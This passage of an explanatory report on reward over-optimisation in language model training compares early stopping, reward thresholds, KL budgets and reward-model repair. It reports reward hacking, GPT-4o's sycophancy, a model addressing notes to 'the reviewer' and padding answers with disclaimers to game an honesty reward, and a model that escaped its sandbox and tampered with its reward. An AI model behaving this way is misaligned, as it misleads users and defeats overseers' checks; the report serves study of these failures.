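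When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The reward value at which quality peaked, which they call the proxy point, was not the best threshold once the rewards were combined, because the two rewards are correlated. They therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used its highest point, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, as the thresholds. Training with this pair gave better results than training with the two separate proxy points.

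Their most successful method keeps the policy as close to the reference model as possible while holding both rewards at their thresholds. Each reward has a weight that training adjusts:

- If the reward is below its threshold, its weight rises and the policy works harder on it.
- If the reward is above its threshold, its weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down.

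With a single reward, the policy closest to the reference model that reaches a given average reward is also the optimum of the ordinary KL-penalised objective for some β. For example, if two responses are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0, a target of 0.8 gives an 80–20 split, which is the optimum at β = 0.72. The developer chooses a reward level instead of β, and the program finds the matching β. The method is more useful with several rewards, because it also finds how much weight each one needs.

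The method that held both rewards at their thresholds finished slightly ahead of one that only kept them from falling below, and both beat ordinary PPO. A version that maximised the rewards without letting them exceed the thresholds did less well, apparently because its training was unstable. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, the policy held at its thresholds was more stable than the one trained with ordinary PPO, whose fixed reward weights they had tuned for the shorter run. Holding the rewards at their thresholds therefore makes the length of the run matter less, which a stopping rule cannot do.

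The thresholds still have to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. For intent, 10% is about 0.05, a large error given that scores in the run trained on intent alone ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.50.

Finding the thresholds took ten preliminary runs. To reduce the amount of training, Moskovitz and colleagues tried searching within a single run. The search repeatedly trains the policy to a pair of thresholds, measures quality there and uses the result to choose the next pair. The run was twice the normal length but used less than a fifth of the full procedure's training steps, and the final policy performed well. The search sometimes settled on a good pair instead of the best one. The task may also have been easy, since only a small range of thresholds was achievable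 and the starting values could already have included a good pair.

The method is also harder to apply to learned preferences, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. A threshold found for one reward model does not carry over to its replacement, so the developer has to repeat the search after every retraining.

Dai and colleagues criticise the method for keeping the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is still accurate, so it may miss better responses further away. Every version of the method also needs some measure of true quality during training, to find or adjust the thresholds.

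## What does early stopping cost, and what does it miss?

Early stopping gives up any improvement a longer run would have brought, which averaged 10% to 44% of the reward in Karwowski and colleagues' artificial problems. Early stopping is harder with language models because they learn many skills in one run, and the developer has to choose a single checkpoint for all of them.

### One checkpoint for every skill

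Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reply to patients as a counsellor would. The reward model came from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, where the policy's score rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average over the last quarter of the 200-step run:

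| What MindEval rates | Best checkpoint | End of the run | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 0.23 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 0.25 |
| Natural, unrepetitive language | 3.29 | 2.52 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 0.30 |

The natural language score fell about six times as much as clinical accuracy. A developer who watched only clinical accuracy might have attributed the drop to noise and continued the run.

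These figures show uneven damage, but not that each skill had its own best stopping point. Runs with several rewards provide better evidence for that. Moskovitz and colleagues call early stopping "problematic" for combined rewards because each reward stops being a good guide to quality at a different value. Bai and colleagues likewise over-optimised for harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve.

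An invented example shows roughly how much quality early stopping can lose. Suppose response quality peaks after 400 steps on half the prompts and after 1,600 on the other half, with the same gain at each peak. Suppose also that quality follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, and that distance from the reference model grows in proportion to the number of steps.

| Stop after | Share of best gain, early-peaking prompts | Share of best gain, late-peaking prompts | Average |
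|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 528 steps | 95% | 70% | 82% |
| 1,000 steps | 21% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,600 steps | −155% | 100% | −27% |

With a single stopping point, the highest possible average is 82%, reached at 528 steps. By then, performance on the early-peaking prompts is already declining, while the late-peaking prompts still have 30% of their gain to come.

A developer could drop each group of prompts from training once it has peaked, but training on the remaining prompts would still change the answers to the dropped ones, because all prompts share the same model weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares one policy shared across prompts with a separate policy for each prompt, using verifiable rewards. Sharing reduced reward hacking under some conditions and greatly increased it under others. With plain gradient descent, the shared policy went from hacking 5%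 of the time at one end of the range tested to 100% at the other, and its accuracy fell from 93% to zero. The separate policies hacked less than the base model throughout.

A strong KL penalty was a poor substitute for early stopping in those experiments. In one setting where sharing had reduced hacking, raising β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### Sudden shifts

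A stopping rule triggered by decline works best if the decline is gradual. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can be abrupt. They trained agents in four simulations (road traffic, a response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid) with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. With five of these proxies, true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour once the agent's neural network passed a certain size.

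In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the cars on the highway go faster. Because there were more cars on the highway than on the ramp, this raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

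This is limited evidence about early stopping, because the sudden shifts appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, and none of them was a language model. Pan and colleagues did vary the length of training in the Atari game, where true reward first rose with the proxy and later fell. The jump in Miao and colleagues' cluster index between steps 600 and 700 is more direct evidence of a sudden change within a single language model run. The shifts with size still matter to a developer who tunes a stopping rule on a small model to save money and then applies it to a large one, because the large model may learn an exploit that the small one never did.

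Pan and colleagues also tested whether simple detectors could identify bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 89% on one traffic task and 45% on the COVID-19 task. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88% on the COVID-19 task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. These scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they suggest that a detector that works for one flaw may be useless for another.

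A rule that stops training after several falls in a row can also miss a sudden fall, because the scores may drop once and then level off. The developer can still go back to the best checkpoint, but only if they saved it and the fall showed up in the benchmark scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL budget stops the policy before it has moved far from the reference model, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Such errors are rarely very large, but the probability of a large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero and their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

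Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, but once in a while it writes a response with an enormous error in its favour. Let q be the probability that the reference model writes a response overscored by more than t points. The new policy raises this probability to p = 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to the average proxy reward. If it changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

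p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e^−t:

| Overscored by more than | How often the new policy does this | KL with a heavy tail (nats per response) | KL with a light tail (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

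With a light tail, the extra reward requires about 10 nats however the policy obtains it. With a heavy tail, this requirement shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. A limit of 1 nat would rule out every policy in the light-tailed column and allow two of the three in the heavy-tailed one.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because the policy in the last row writes ordinary responses 999 times in 1,000 and most users would notice nothing. But a sample of 100 responses would miss the exploit about 90% of the time, so the developer may not find out that the training run they paid for did not improve the model.

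It is also doubtful that current reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sequences with two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model would score extremely highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. They could not search every possible string, but capping the reward would rule out the problem in any case. Training may also never find these policies, even where they exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find them if the developer caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting the penalty to hold it at a target.

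Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either, because the theory's reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of true quality. Over-optimisation in practice suggests that they often are not. For example, a reward model may overrate answers for flattery that makes them worse.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a clearer failure of the KL penalty. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 against a language model judge that gave scores without reasoning first. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

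### Whether stopping preserves variety

A run loses most of its entropy early, so a rule that stops training when quality peaks will usually act too late to preserve it. Much of the variety is also lost before reinforcement learning begins. By Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, skipping the last stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training would have kept 39% of the base model's variety in meaning instead of 34%. In the Think model, variety rose slightly during that stage, mainly in programming and summarisation. The stage used verifiable rewards, so the results could differ for reinforcement learning against a preference model.

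*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tracked move variety and accuracy during supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on games. In most cases, variety collapsed in the first few passes through the data, much faster than accuracy improved and by more than the improvement required. Stopping early enough to keep the variety would have meant giving up most of the learning.

The loss of variety can also spread to prompts on which the model has learned nothing yet. In training with verifiable rewards, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that variety fell even further on questions the policy had not solved than on average. The policy eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of attempts.

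Some narrowing does come from exploiting the reward, and early stopping helps with that. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. By the end of the run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In the counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The best checkpoint scored much higher for natural, unrepetitive language than the final one, so stopping there would have avoided part of the damage.

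Early stopping would not have restored the variety that earlier training stages removed. Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover it in the Think models by making them answer without reasoning first, but variety hardly changed on most tasks, and accuracy on the HumanEval programming problems fell by 32%.

### When the checks approve a bad model

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed most of the checks a developer might use to choose a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

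The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

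Offline evaluations and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers were uneasy about the model, mostly about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results despite the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

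The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials, and the reward came from the same kind of feedback. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, the reward and the trial contain the same error, and a model trained on the reward will tend to do well in the trial. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) studies the related problem of automatically improving prompts and argues that a sound stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality. OpenAI's testers came closer to being such a source than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks did.

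OpenAI was deciding whether to release a finished model, not when to stop a training run. It has not published the training curves, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. But a stopping rule based on the same evaluations and clicks would not have flagged a problem.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that it would block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test doesn't detect other problems, such as the goblins that appeared seven months later. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. A checkpoint chosen by average approval cannot suit all of them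 either.

Stopping signals can also mislead a developer into choosing a worse checkpoint. In DPO, the obvious signal is the loss on held-out comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that higher values of this loss went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss gave a worse model. Developers can instead pause training, sample responses and have a judge compare them, although this takes time and the judge makes mistakes. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that early stopping is not an option because developers can't monitor the win rate during training.

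Most signals also measure only the final answer. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, the reward model never scored the policy's reasoning, yet the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### Rolling back without repairing the reward

Stopping prevents further damage from a faulty reward, but the fault remains when training resumes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a case in which the company both returned to an earlier checkpoint and fixed the source of the problem.

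In February 2026, during reinforcement learning of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that didn't. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits. It also changed the training environments (the tasks together with their rewards) to prevent the habits from recurring.

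If Anthropic had only rolled the model back, the same rewards would have pushed it in the same direction. Anthropic describes no run that resumed without the changes, so how quickly the habits would have returned is unknown. The run also included coding and other tasks, so it went well beyond preference rewards. The honesty reward is the closest parallel to a learned preference, because it was meant to encourage honesty but rewarded the appearance of it.

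Anthropic lost only three days to the rollback because it caught the problem quickly. It had been slower with Claude Sonnet 3.7, detecting the model's tendency to hack rewards only late in training, and it began building monitoring tools in response. By the spring of 2026, it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' correct alarms as false, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

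To see what could happen without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own hackable environments. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model it started from, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The case was extreme by design, but it suggests that a faulty reward can still do harm after training has stopped.

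### Repairing the reward and continuing

The main alternative to stopping is to repair the reward model and keep training. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, four rounds of retraining kept the gold score positive at KL divergences above 200 nats per response, where it had collapsed in the first round. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from every round, was less effective but still much better than a single round. Combining the old and new reward models instead of their data did no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, though, some of these combinations did almost as well as pooling the data.

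But retraining worked most reliably when the policy was reset to its supervised checkpoint in every round, which discards more training than early stopping does. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They also tried averaging the weights from before and after each round. That policy improved steadily but did not catch up with the reset policy, and averaging could not recover runs that had badly over-optimised. They therefore recommend early stopping for developers who want to build on an existing policy.

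The four rounds took about 35 hours per random seed on one A100 GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. That is modest, but the models were tiny by current standards, and the gold model supplied the labels, whereas a company would need new human judgements in every round.

Baldo and colleagues found less benefit from retraining. They took the tricks their counselling model had learned, built about 15,000 new comparisons that favoured responses without them, and added these to the original 30,000. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test data, against 78.5% for the old one. The new policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the tricks it learned were new. They retrained only once, and the added comparisons came from automatic judgements instead of fresh preferences, so the result does not contradict Wolf and colleagues' findings. But it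 suggests that repairing a reward model's known faults leaves many others.

Their preferred method, Dynalize, makes repairs during the run. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties, and each one that applies costs the response half a point. Baldo and colleagues compared this with training on the reward model alone:

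| Task | Reward model alone, end of run | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Dynalize, end of run | Dynalize, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.39 | 3.69 | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Story writing (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have closed two-thirds of the gap to the end of the Dynalize run in counselling and 60% in story writing. That is a good result for a method that doesn't change the reward. The true shares are probably a little lower, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, while the end-of-run figures are averages.

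Dynalize needs a judge for every response, and it can only penalise habits that have already appeared. Because the policy trains against the penalties, they are no longer an independent sign of quality. Both Dynalize runs finished below their best checkpoints. Some of that drop may be noise, but stopping early may help even a developer who continuously repairs the reward.
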